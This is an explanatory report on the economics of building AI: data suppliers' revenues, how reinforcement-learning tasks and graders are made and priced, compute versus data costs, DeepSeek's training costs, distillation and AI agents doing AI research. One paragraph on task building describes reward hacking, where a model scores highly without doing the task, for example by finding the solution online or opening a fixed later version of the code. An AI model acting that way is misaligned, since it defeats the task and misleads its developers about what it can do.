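| Supplier | Latest reported revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion, annualised | June 2026 |
| Handshake | over $1 billion, annualised | early 2026 |
| Micro1 | $500 million, annualised | 2026 |
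| Snorkel AI | over $350 million, annualised | September 2026 |
| Surge AI | over $1 billion | 2024 |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 |

The Handshake and Micro1 figures come from a TechCrunch report summarised by Inc. Russia, and the Snorkel figure comes from Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. The Surge figure comes from 2025 press reports. Scale AI expected $2 billion for 2025, but Meta bought 49% of the company that June for $14.3 billion, and Meta's rivals moved business to other suppliers.

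An annualised revenue figure is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it is higher than what customers paid over the past year. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Information. Model developers provided 91% of that revenue, and Mercor paid about two thirds of the revenue to its contractors.

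Their pay depends heavily on skill. A site that recruits for Surge AI has advertised about $20 an hour for general work and $40 for programming. Mercor said in October 2025 that its experts earned over $85 an hour on average. The Surge AI figures are advertised rates and the Mercor figure is the company's own, and none of them account for unpaid waiting between projects.

Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. At $85 an hour, that buys about 47,000 hours of work. The 2,000 person-years spent on Cyc over four decades come to four million hours, which Mercor's contractors would work in less than three months.

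### How a practice task is made

These suppliers build reinforcement-learning environments and tasks, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model can act, such as a copy of a website or a folder of code. A task adds an instruction and a grader, the program that scores the result.

A builder can make a programming task by copying a real project as it stood just before someone fixed a bug. The instruction is to fix the bug, and the grader runs tests that fail until the bug is fixed. For office work, the builder writes a working copy of a program such as Excel. An expert then adds an instruction, such as to make a table of revenue by region, and a reference answer. One copy of Excel can be used for hundreds of tasks. If a task has no exact answer, another language model can grade the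 attempt against an expert's rubric.

The builder must also check whether the task teaches the model anything. During training, the model might attempt it 64 times, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the training program compares each score with the average. If 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25, and the program makes the successful approaches more likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

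Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of its attempts at a task. At 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 73%. If the model never succeeds, the task's builder may ask a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer, to check that it is possible. Developers may drop a task once a model passes it about 70% of the time.

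Much of the remaining work is preventing reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. It might find the solution online, or open a later version of the project in which the bug is already fixed. Builders close the loophole and run the model again to look for others, often repeating this many times.

### The price of a task and how far it stretches

Simple copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to SemiAnalysis. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a faithful copy of Slack at around $300,000. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. If Mercor keeps a third of what it charges, an expert who earns $85 an hour costs the developer about $125 an hour, so the price of a task would cover 1.5 to 16 hours of expert time.

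The hardest tasks cost more. Prices above $10,000 were rare when Barber and Denain did their interviews. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese account of a discussion among SemiAnalysis's analysts, reports that high-quality software-engineering tasks had passed that price by July 2026.

A developer can copy a task for free and use it to train several models, test them, or produce examples of good work for them to imitate. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that each task is used in five training runs, with 64 attempts per run. A task that costs $200 to $2,000 then yields 320 scored attempts, at 63 cents to $6.25 each. In 2023, researchers at Google estimated that paying a person to compare two summaries cost about 67 cents. A task therefore costs much more than a comparison, but the price per score has risen far less. However, a model probably learns less from 320 attempts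 at one problem than it would from 320 different problems.

This reuse is limited because a developer usually uses a task only a couple of times within a single run, according to Mechanize, and the task may soon be too easy for a better model. Suppliers also reuse tasks by selling them to several developers. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, roughly enough to replace four or five separate sales. Micro1's gross margin on ready-made data is 80% to 90%, according to Inc. Russia. Mercor's, on mostly made-to-order work, was 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

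The computing for each task also costs money. Mechanize assumes that an attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million:

0.5 million tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480 per run

Computing for five runs costs $2,400. A $200 task accounts for 8% of the combined cost of task and computing, and a $2,000 task for 45%. Mechanize argues that data and compute are complements, so developers should pay for good tasks rather than waste expensive computing on bad ones. Mechanize sells such tasks, but its argument is sound, because a broken grader makes the computing worthless however little the task cost.

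The $15 may be too high, because it looks like the price customers pay rather than the cost of running the machines. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving customers. At that margin, the machine time for five runs would cost only $360, less than even a $500 task. But a developer that is short of computing may have to turn away paying customers to train a model, and then the customer price is the right one to use.

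### Does human data cost more than compute?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zhu and Kang compared the combined estimated 2024 revenues of major data suppliers, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the reported computing costs of that year's leading models, among them GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. The revenues were 3.1 times the computing costs, and they concluded that human data would become the bottleneck for AI progress if the trends continued.

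The two totals cover different activities. The suppliers' revenue includes data for unreleased models, for tests and for customers that don't build frontier models, such as carmakers. The computing costs cover only the final training runs of the selected models, as Zhu and Kang state in their footnotes. If final runs used a tenth of research compute, as in the estimate for OpenAI in 2024, including the rest would lower the ratio from 3.1 to 0.31. Including the data that developers produce themselves would raise the ratio, but producing it would have to cost more than twice as much as all the data they bought to make the two totals equal.

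Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in total on computing in 2024, according to Business Standard. That is more than Scale AI and Surge AI together appear to have earned from all their customers that year.

Zhu and Kang's growth figures are even less reliable. They report that data costs rose 88-fold from 2023 to 2024 while computing costs rose only 1.3-fold. An 88-fold rise cannot describe the whole market, because Scale AI's $870 million divided by 88 is about $10 million, and Scale was already taking in hundreds of millions of dollars a year by 2023. Zhu and Kang attribute the rise largely to Mercor, which was growing from almost nothing, and don't expect such growth to last. The 1.3-fold figure is also a poor guide to what developers spent on computing. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023,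 so its spending rose more than fivefold in 2024.

They also compare the costs of data and computing for two models. MiniMax spent about $500,000 on computing for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model, which used about 140,000 problems. At an assumed $100 each, the problems would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples. At the same price, the examples would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing. Data would remain the larger cost in both cases even at $10 each.

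But these figures, like Kandpal and Raffel's estimates, are replacement costs, not what the builders paid. MiniMax generated many of its problems with programs. Even if it had paid $14 million, that would have been a tenth of the roughly $141 million it spent on research compute in the first nine months of 2025. Both computing figures also leave out the earlier training of the model the builders started from.

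SemiAnalysis puts the laboratories' data budgets for 2026 at over $10 billion. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic will spend about $29 billion on compute that year if its fourth-quarter spending matches its third.

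| Comparison | Data as a share of computing |
|---|---|
| Suppliers' revenue and final training runs, 2024 (Zhu and Kang) | 310% |
| The same, with final runs at a tenth of research compute | 31% |
| All laboratories' data budgets and the computing of OpenAI and Anthropic alone, 2026 | 13% |
| Anthropic's discussed budget for environments and nine months of its computing, 2026 | 5% |

The third row would be lower if it included computing by Google, Meta and other developers. The $10 billion is the analysts' figure, and the suppliers' known revenues account for only part of it. Mercor earned about $560 million from all model developers in the first half of 2026, equal to 6% of Anthropic's compute bill for the same months.

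Anthropic's accounts set an upper limit on its data spending that doesn't depend on any supplier's figures. All its costs other than compute and marketing, including data, came to at most about $5.4 billion in that half-year, less than it spent on compute for training, research and internal use. Much of the $5.4 billion went to staff pay, so data probably cost far less.

Zhu and Kang's claim still holds for a team that starts from someone else's model. Such a team needs little computing, so a few hundred expert examples can be its largest expense. Zhu and Kang also recommend that organisations tracking computing should track spending on human data, and the gaps in these figures are a good reason to do so.

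Chinese developers may spend a larger share of their money on data than American ones do, though there is little evidence. The six largest together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. That averages $83 million each, which is substantial for a company of MiniMax's size but small for Alibaba or ByteDance.

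*A Stargate for Data*, by the blogger willdepue, forecasts that spending on training data will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030 and that laboratories will invest as much in data as in compute. Spending would have to grow 78% a year to rise from $10 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2030, and several suppliers are growing faster than that now. Matching spending on compute would be much harder, because Anthropic's five largest computing contracts alone will eventually average $103 billion a year.

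### What can replace the experts

Developers have strong reasons to find cheaper sources of training data, and the cheapest is another model. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model writes an answer, criticises it against a written principle and then rewrites it. After training on the rewritten answers, the model compares pairs of new answers using the same kind of principle. These comparisons replace the contractors' rankings used in InstructGPT. The Google researchers who priced a human comparison at 67 cents priced a model's at about six cents. The models they trained on each kind of feedback wrote summaries about equally well.

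Anthropic still relied on people to write the principles and judge which answers were helpful. A model may also miss mistakes in work it can't do itself. Developers hire experts for that kind of work, so AI feedback replaces routine judgements first.

Models can also write the practice problems, but it is hard to get a reliable answer to a problem the model cannot yet solve. Developers can work backwards, for example by breaking a working program and asking the model to repair it. They can also let the model make many attempts and keep those that pass a check. Another method, called distillation, is to copy a stronger model's answers, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy.

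Suppliers already combine these methods with human work. Snorkel's experts devise the scenarios, tasks and rubrics, while AI does much of the checking. Its chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that all useful training data would have some human input for the foreseeable future and would also need automated methods. He has a commercial interest in both predictions, but Mercor's spending is consistent with them. The company spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, which exclude contractors' pay, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). If Mercor's roughly 400 employees earn $200,000 each, it spends about $240 million a year on running models, a sixth of what it pays contractors.

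Automatic checking probably saves the most labour per attempt. Once somebody has written tests for a program, a computer can score a million attempts without further human work. But tests miss qualities that a good programmer would notice, such as whether the code will be easy to change later. There are even fewer exact tests for legal advice and medical diagnosis. A model can grade this work with a rubric, but an expert has to decide what belongs in the rubric and check that a high score means good work.

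### An expense or a bottleneck?

Data is a small share of the cost of building AI, but it can still be a bottleneck if developers cannot buy more of the same quality at the same price.

On quantity alone, expert work looks much less scarce than accelerators. AI developers can buy more hours of it quickly. Mercor's annualised revenue doubled in four months, and Snorkel's rose from about $20 million to over $350 million in a year. By contrast, Anthropic orders most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead.

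Quality is harder to buy. A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed had little trouble finding experts but found it hard to manage them and check their work. A researcher added that contractors may secretly use a language model to do the job, and that few people can supervise the process well. Another founder could have sold more tasks but couldn't make them fast enough at the required standard. Cyc had a similar problem when larger teams produced less coherent work. These are the views of a few people, several of whom sell environments, but they explain why a developer with plenty of money might still have too few good tasks.

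The demand for new tasks may also last, because skills that models learn through reinforcement learning transfer poorly to unfamiliar work. Scale AI's head of product for this kind of training told Kantrowitz that there is some transfer but also "fundamental limitations". If so, developers will need new tasks for each occupation, and harder ones whenever models master the existing ones. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* expects a shortage of data to slow rapid AI progress but not stop it. It argues that better methods let developers reach the same ability with less data as well as less compute, so progress in methods doesn't depend on ever larger datasets.

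Frontier developers spend a lot on elicitation, but little compared with what they spend on computing. Elicitation can be a bottleneck for particular skills, especially those that no program can check and few people can judge. The evidence for a general bottleneck is weak, because developers report a shortage of computing even as the supply of expert work doubles within months.

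## Repeating GPT-2 and building DeepSeek: who can afford to catch up

Matching an older model gets cheaper over time, even as frontier developers spend more because each new model has to be better than the last. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, is the best-documented case of this falling cost because people have trained equivalents many times and published the cost of each attempt.

### GPT-2 for $40

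OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 units for a week. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calculated that this cost about $43,000 at the time, when each unit rented for $8 an hour (quoted in Willison, 2026). The web page for Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a free set of programs for training small language models, lists the fastest training runs to produce a model that beats GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. Every run uses a server with eight H100 chips, which rents for about $24 an hour.

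| Date | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (OpenAI) | 168 | $43,000 |
| October 2025 | 12 | $288 |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 | $48 |
| 14 March 2026 | 1.65 | $40 |

The October time comes from Willison (2025) and the last one from RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects. The total fall is about 1,100-fold in seven years, or 2.7-fold a year. Karpathy's figure of 2.5-fold a year only covers the period up to the January run.

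The 1,100-fold fall is about ten halvings, and two estimates suggest that cheaper hardware accounts for roughly three of them and everything else for seven. At the average rate since 2012 (1.40-fold a year, by the MIT FutureTech figures), hardware would have become about 11 times cheaper. List prices give a smaller gain of about six times as much calculation per dollar. Google rented out the TPU v3 as a board of four chips with a combined peak of 420 trillion FLOP per second for $8 an hour, while an H100 reaches 990 trillion for $3.

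"Everything else" amounts to a gain of 100-fold to 170-fold, or about twofold a year. Some of that gain comes from keeping the chips busy. The January run used 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP, according to the copy of the project's documentation on Mintlify, which is half of what the eight chips could have done in that time. Most of the rest is algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better training text. Switching to an Nvidia dataset brought the largest single improvement between January and 4 March, cutting the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

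Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested how much the text matters by training small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold compared with the text used for GPT-2, while the newest recipe cut it only 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give, so the separate gains partly overlap.

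Karpathy's runs improved faster than that, probably because he and his contributors were optimising for one score on one machine. In a similar contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and made one small model train 31 times faster, according to METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do. That is a more than sixfold speedup per year, but not all of these tricks would work on a large model.

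The $40 also leaves out the cost of finding the improvements. In May 2026 the company Prime Intellect had AI programs search for a better training method for the same speedrun. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the programs used about 14,000 hours on H200s, a slightly newer chip than the H100, to reduce the record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930. Even at $3 an hour, that 2% gain would have cost $42,000, nearly as much as training GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone can now use the better method for free, so the price of repeating a result can fall to almost nothing even when the research behind it was expensive.

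### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how quickly better methods and data reduce the compute needed for pre-training. The estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's own guess, which also covers post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

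The estimates vary partly because data is scarce. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and tests become too easy after a few years, so a trend line may be based on only a handful of models. Some estimates also rely on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill showed that dropping this assumption could reduce the rate in one such estimate to as little as a ninth of its original value.

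Researchers also use the same name for different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that all imply a halving time of six to eight months. Two are for the compute needed to train a model, and the third is for the cost of running one, which has fallen mostly because developers distil large models into small ones. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

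Some methods save more compute the more compute a developer has, and this is the most important factor in who can catch up. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. They trained small versions of both at several sizes and measured how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the Transformer at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the Transformer's advantage by about 2.6.

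Most other improvements saved a small fraction of compute, and that fraction was the same at every size. Gundlach and colleagues removed newer components from a small Transformer one at a time and found that most saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings gave a 21.7-fold reduction in compute relative to the LSTM, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction.

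Extending these results to the training runs of 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which also matters more in large runs. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain hardware would make in a decade by doubling every two years.

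If this is right, a small builder benefits much less from published methods than the headline rates suggest, and a large builder would have to keep buying more compute to sustain the same rate of progress. But Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP, so their figure for 2023 extrapolates the trend to more than 100,000 times as much compute, and a slightly different slope would change it considerably. They also left out post-training, where much of the recent progress has been.

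Better data may have the opposite effect. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting text helps small models most, because a small model has little room for material it doesn't need. They didn't test this on large models. If they are right, small builders gain less than average from new designs and more than average from new datasets, many of which are free to download. That fits the nanochat record, where a new dataset helped more than any other single change.

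### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

GPT-2 is weak by current standards. Karpathy compares talking to a nanochat model to talking to a kindergartener. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with the best American ones, and reported a training cost of $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a version that reasons at length before answering, and it later reported that the extra training cost $294,000. Many people took the two figures as the price of building a frontier model.

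In its papers, DeepSeek calculated these figures by multiplying the hours of chip time in the successful runs by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chip was the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections to other chips to comply with American export rules.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: bulk training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
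| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1-Zero, a trial version of R1 | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| R1: making examples to learn from | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1: final version | 41,000 | $0.08 million |

The $294,000 is the sum of the last three rows. R1 started from V3, so anyone without a model like V3 would have had to pay the $5.6 million as well.

DeepSeek says the V3 figure excludes earlier research and experiments. If development took four to ten times the compute of the final run, as estimated for other developers, V3 would have needed $22 million to $56 million of compute. If staff made up a quarter of the total cost, as at MiniMax and Z.ai, developing V3 would have cost around $30 million to $75 million.

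DeepSeek also owned its machines, so it didn't actually pay the rent. V3 trained on 2,048 chips for about eight weeks. At $30,000 each, the 2023 price of an H100, the chips alone would have cost $61 million, and the servers and network around them would have roughly doubled that. DeepSeek had many other chips too. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company and the hedge fund behind it had bought well over $1 billion worth of servers.

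The $5.6 million is still a fair figure for the cost of one run, and a low one. GPT-4's final run had cost an estimated $40 million, or perhaps twice that at rental prices. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and did better on most tests. Its run cost between a seventh and a fourteenth as much, which means the cost fell by a factor of three to four and a half a year. That is faster than the fall for GPT-2, but well within the range of estimates for algorithmic progress combined with cheaper chips. DeepSeek's engineers used limited hardware very well, but they also built on two years of other people's progress.

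### Distillation

A developer that is behind can also distil the leader's model by sending it many questions and training its own model to reproduce the answers. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

DeepSeek tested the method by training several smaller models, released by other companies, on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own model R1. One of these, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, solved 73% of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, it solved 47%. Copying R1's reasoning worked better than having the smaller model discover it by practice, and it took much less computation.

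Distillation also saves the cost of elicitation, because the stronger model's answers reflect the demonstrations, grades and practice tasks that its developer bought from experts. Suppose a developer wants 800,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each. At $15 per million tokens, a rival's model would write them for $60,000. Experts charging $125 an hour and taking an hour per solution would cost $100 million, more than a thousand times as much. The experts' solutions might be better and could cover problems no model can solve yet, but for work the leading model can already do, experts have to compete with its much cheaper answers.

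Frontier developers forbid customers to distill their models into competing ones, but struggle to prevent it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek replied in its later paper on R1 that it had not done so deliberately, though the web pages V3 was trained on contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Barron's, in an article that Mint republished, thinks this probably includes rival laboratories that train on Claude's answers. Revenue for the first nine months was $33 billion, so that share comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. This is an upper limit on what rivals paid for training data, because customers can break the terms in other ways, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic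 doesn't offer it.

Anthropic therefore earns money from the practice but loses some of its lead. A company that expects rivals to copy its model within months has less reason to spend heavily on expert data, unless it can earn the money back first. A follower still needs a good enough model to start from.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of what falling costs do to competition. They write a model's performance as

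performance = *A*(*H*(money))

where *H* turns money into computation, and so improves with cheaper hardware, and *A* turns computation into performance, and so improves with algorithmic progress. When either improves, a given performance costs less, which they call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

They imagine three kinds of developer: one that spends heavily to lead the field, one with a moderate budget, and an individual. As costs fall, the biggest spender is the first to reach a new capability. The moderate spender gets there later, and the individual later still. By then the biggest spender has moved on to something better. If a capability takes a $1 billion training run today and its cost falls 2.7-fold a year, as GPT-2's did, a $10 million budget would cover it in under five years and a $100 budget in about 16.

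That assumes the budgets stay fixed. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so what the leaders can achieve with their money grows 6.5-fold a year (2.4 × 2.7), while someone with a constant budget gains only 2.7-fold. Pilz and colleagues expected this growth in spending to widen the gap, and they expected leaders to keep their best methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues found another advantage for large developers, who save more than small ones from the same published method.

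Pilz and colleagues also describe cases in which followers catch up. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and spending more since then has brought almost no useful improvement. When a task has a ceiling like this, the access effect continues while the performance effect fades. In trading or litigation, a small lead can remain valuable because whoever has the slightly better model may win most of the rewards.

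### A lag of four months

The best evidence of how far followers trail comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the internal numbers so that anyone can run or further train them. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

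Under Pilz and colleagues' model, followers would be delayed longer if they had to rely on falling costs alone. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would have to wait for the cost to fall tenfold, which takes more than two years at the rate GPT-2's cost fell. Even if algorithms improved tenfold and hardware 1.4-fold each year, the wait would be about ten months.

Part of the difference may come from the tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The true lag might then be seven or eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. But open models are useful in practice. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues,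 2026) judges that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

Distillation, published research and employees who change jobs probably explain some of the rest, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Some open developers may also spend much more than a tenth of what the leaders spend on a comparable model.

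The four-month lag measures how soon other people can use a capability, not how soon they can build it. A student can download a model that cost a company tens of millions of dollars, but only as long as some well-funded company is willing to give its models away.

### Who has the compute

Few organisations have the hardware to build frontier AI models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents.

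| Developer | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 would be about 0.1% of OpenAI's total. Yet the five frontier labs together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents, probably less than half of the computing power running worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at 12 million to 16 million, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips. Cloud customers, smaller AI companies and the systems that choose advertisements and videos use much of the rest.

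OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's computing power, and theirs kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that the trend can last long, because the world's chip production would start to limit the two companies' growth. Before they reached that limit, smaller developers would find it harder to rent machines, as many already did in 2026.

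### What $100, $10 million and $10 billion can build

At the late-2026 rent of about $3 an hour for an H100, $100 buys 33 chip-hours, enough to train a GPT-2 twice. One person can do it because Karpathy and his contributors have already done the experiments and published the code. The same $100 can achieve much more if it is spent on adapting someone else's model. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere taught an open model with 32 billion parameters to reason at length, using 1,000 examples distilled from a Google model. The training took less than half an hour on 16 H100s, which would cost about $20 at today's rent.

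With $10 million, a start-up or a well-funded university group could pay for one training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which would cost $8.4 million at $3 per GPU-hour, but it couldn't afford a second if the first failed. A more realistic plan is to set aside a quarter of the budget for staff and spend between a tenth and a quarter of the rest on the final run. That would pay for 3.5 × 10^23 to 9 × 10^23 FLOP, one to three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. With the methods and data of 2026, the model would be far better than GPT-3 but well behind the open models that anyone can download. The group would usually do better to start from one of those models and spend its money on expert data for a field it knows well.

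A budget of $10 billion is close to the $12.65 billion that Anthropic spent in total in 2025. If a company spent the $10 billion on building models in the proportions estimated for Anthropic, 58% would go to compute and a tenth of that, about $580 million, to final training runs. At $3 per H100-hour, this buys nearly 3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a frontier model. Perhaps ten companies in the world could raise $10 billion, and they would also need to find about 80,000 H100s for 100 days for the final run alone, when most of the supply for the next year is already sold.

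## AI systems doing AI research: when labour is bought as computing power

A company with enough money and chips still needs people who know what to run on them, and a few years ago many AI researchers considered such people scarcer than computing power. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 researchers in American universities and companies about how much compute they used and how far a lack of it held them back. *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), CSET's report on the survey, found that more of them named talent than compute as an important factor in a project's success. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same survey but counts more than 500 participants. It found that respondents worried more about talent and data than about compute, and that universities and companies differed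 little in this.

The survey is good evidence about the field as a whole but poor evidence about its frontier. A typical respondent could rent another chip for a few dollars an hour but couldn't easily hire another good researcher. The survey's lead author, Musser (2023), urged policymakers to think about the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". The answers also date from June and July 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, according to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, an archive of the questionnaire and code. In 2023 CSET still thought the computing needs of the largest models were growing more slowly, but Anthropic's compute bill nearly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026.

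### How much of the work AI does

Developers can now buy some of that talent as computing time. In Anthropic's early years, its staff wrote all their own code, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. From 2023 they copied snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used coding agents that could write entire files. An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, running programs and reading the results.

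According to Anthropic's prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a single line or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also doesn't give the amount of code that goes into use without human edits. The figures come from internal records that no outsider has verified, and they promote a product Anthropic sells. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure, which showed that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose only about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Either output rose more than fivefold in one quarter or the two measures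 count different things.

More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic by mid-2026. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that when one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit the overall gain. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and became 45 times faster, the engineer would get slightly less than twice as much work done.

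By a broader measure, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research jobs, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. The company again relied on its own measurements. By mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this shows how much work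 OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours on a successful one.

OpenAI's agents also often needed help. People intervened at least once in over half of the completed tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI's staff found them especially good at troubleshooting, and fewer researchers came to the office hours that several teams held to help with experiments.

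AI systems may soon do some of the planning too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by people and by Claude. Models released in 2025 did better than the human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

### Agents, experiments and customers on the same chips

By August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that is $150,000 a year, a little under half the $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues took as typical pay for the people who built GPT-4. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year, over five times that pay.

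Anthropic passed a similar point in April, when the value of its internal Claude use first exceeded its monthly staff costs excluding equity, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. That value about doubled every month between January and September, growing more than 250-fold. The value is also based on customer prices. At the margin Tom's Hardware calculated for Anthropic, the machine time in April cost far less than the staff did.

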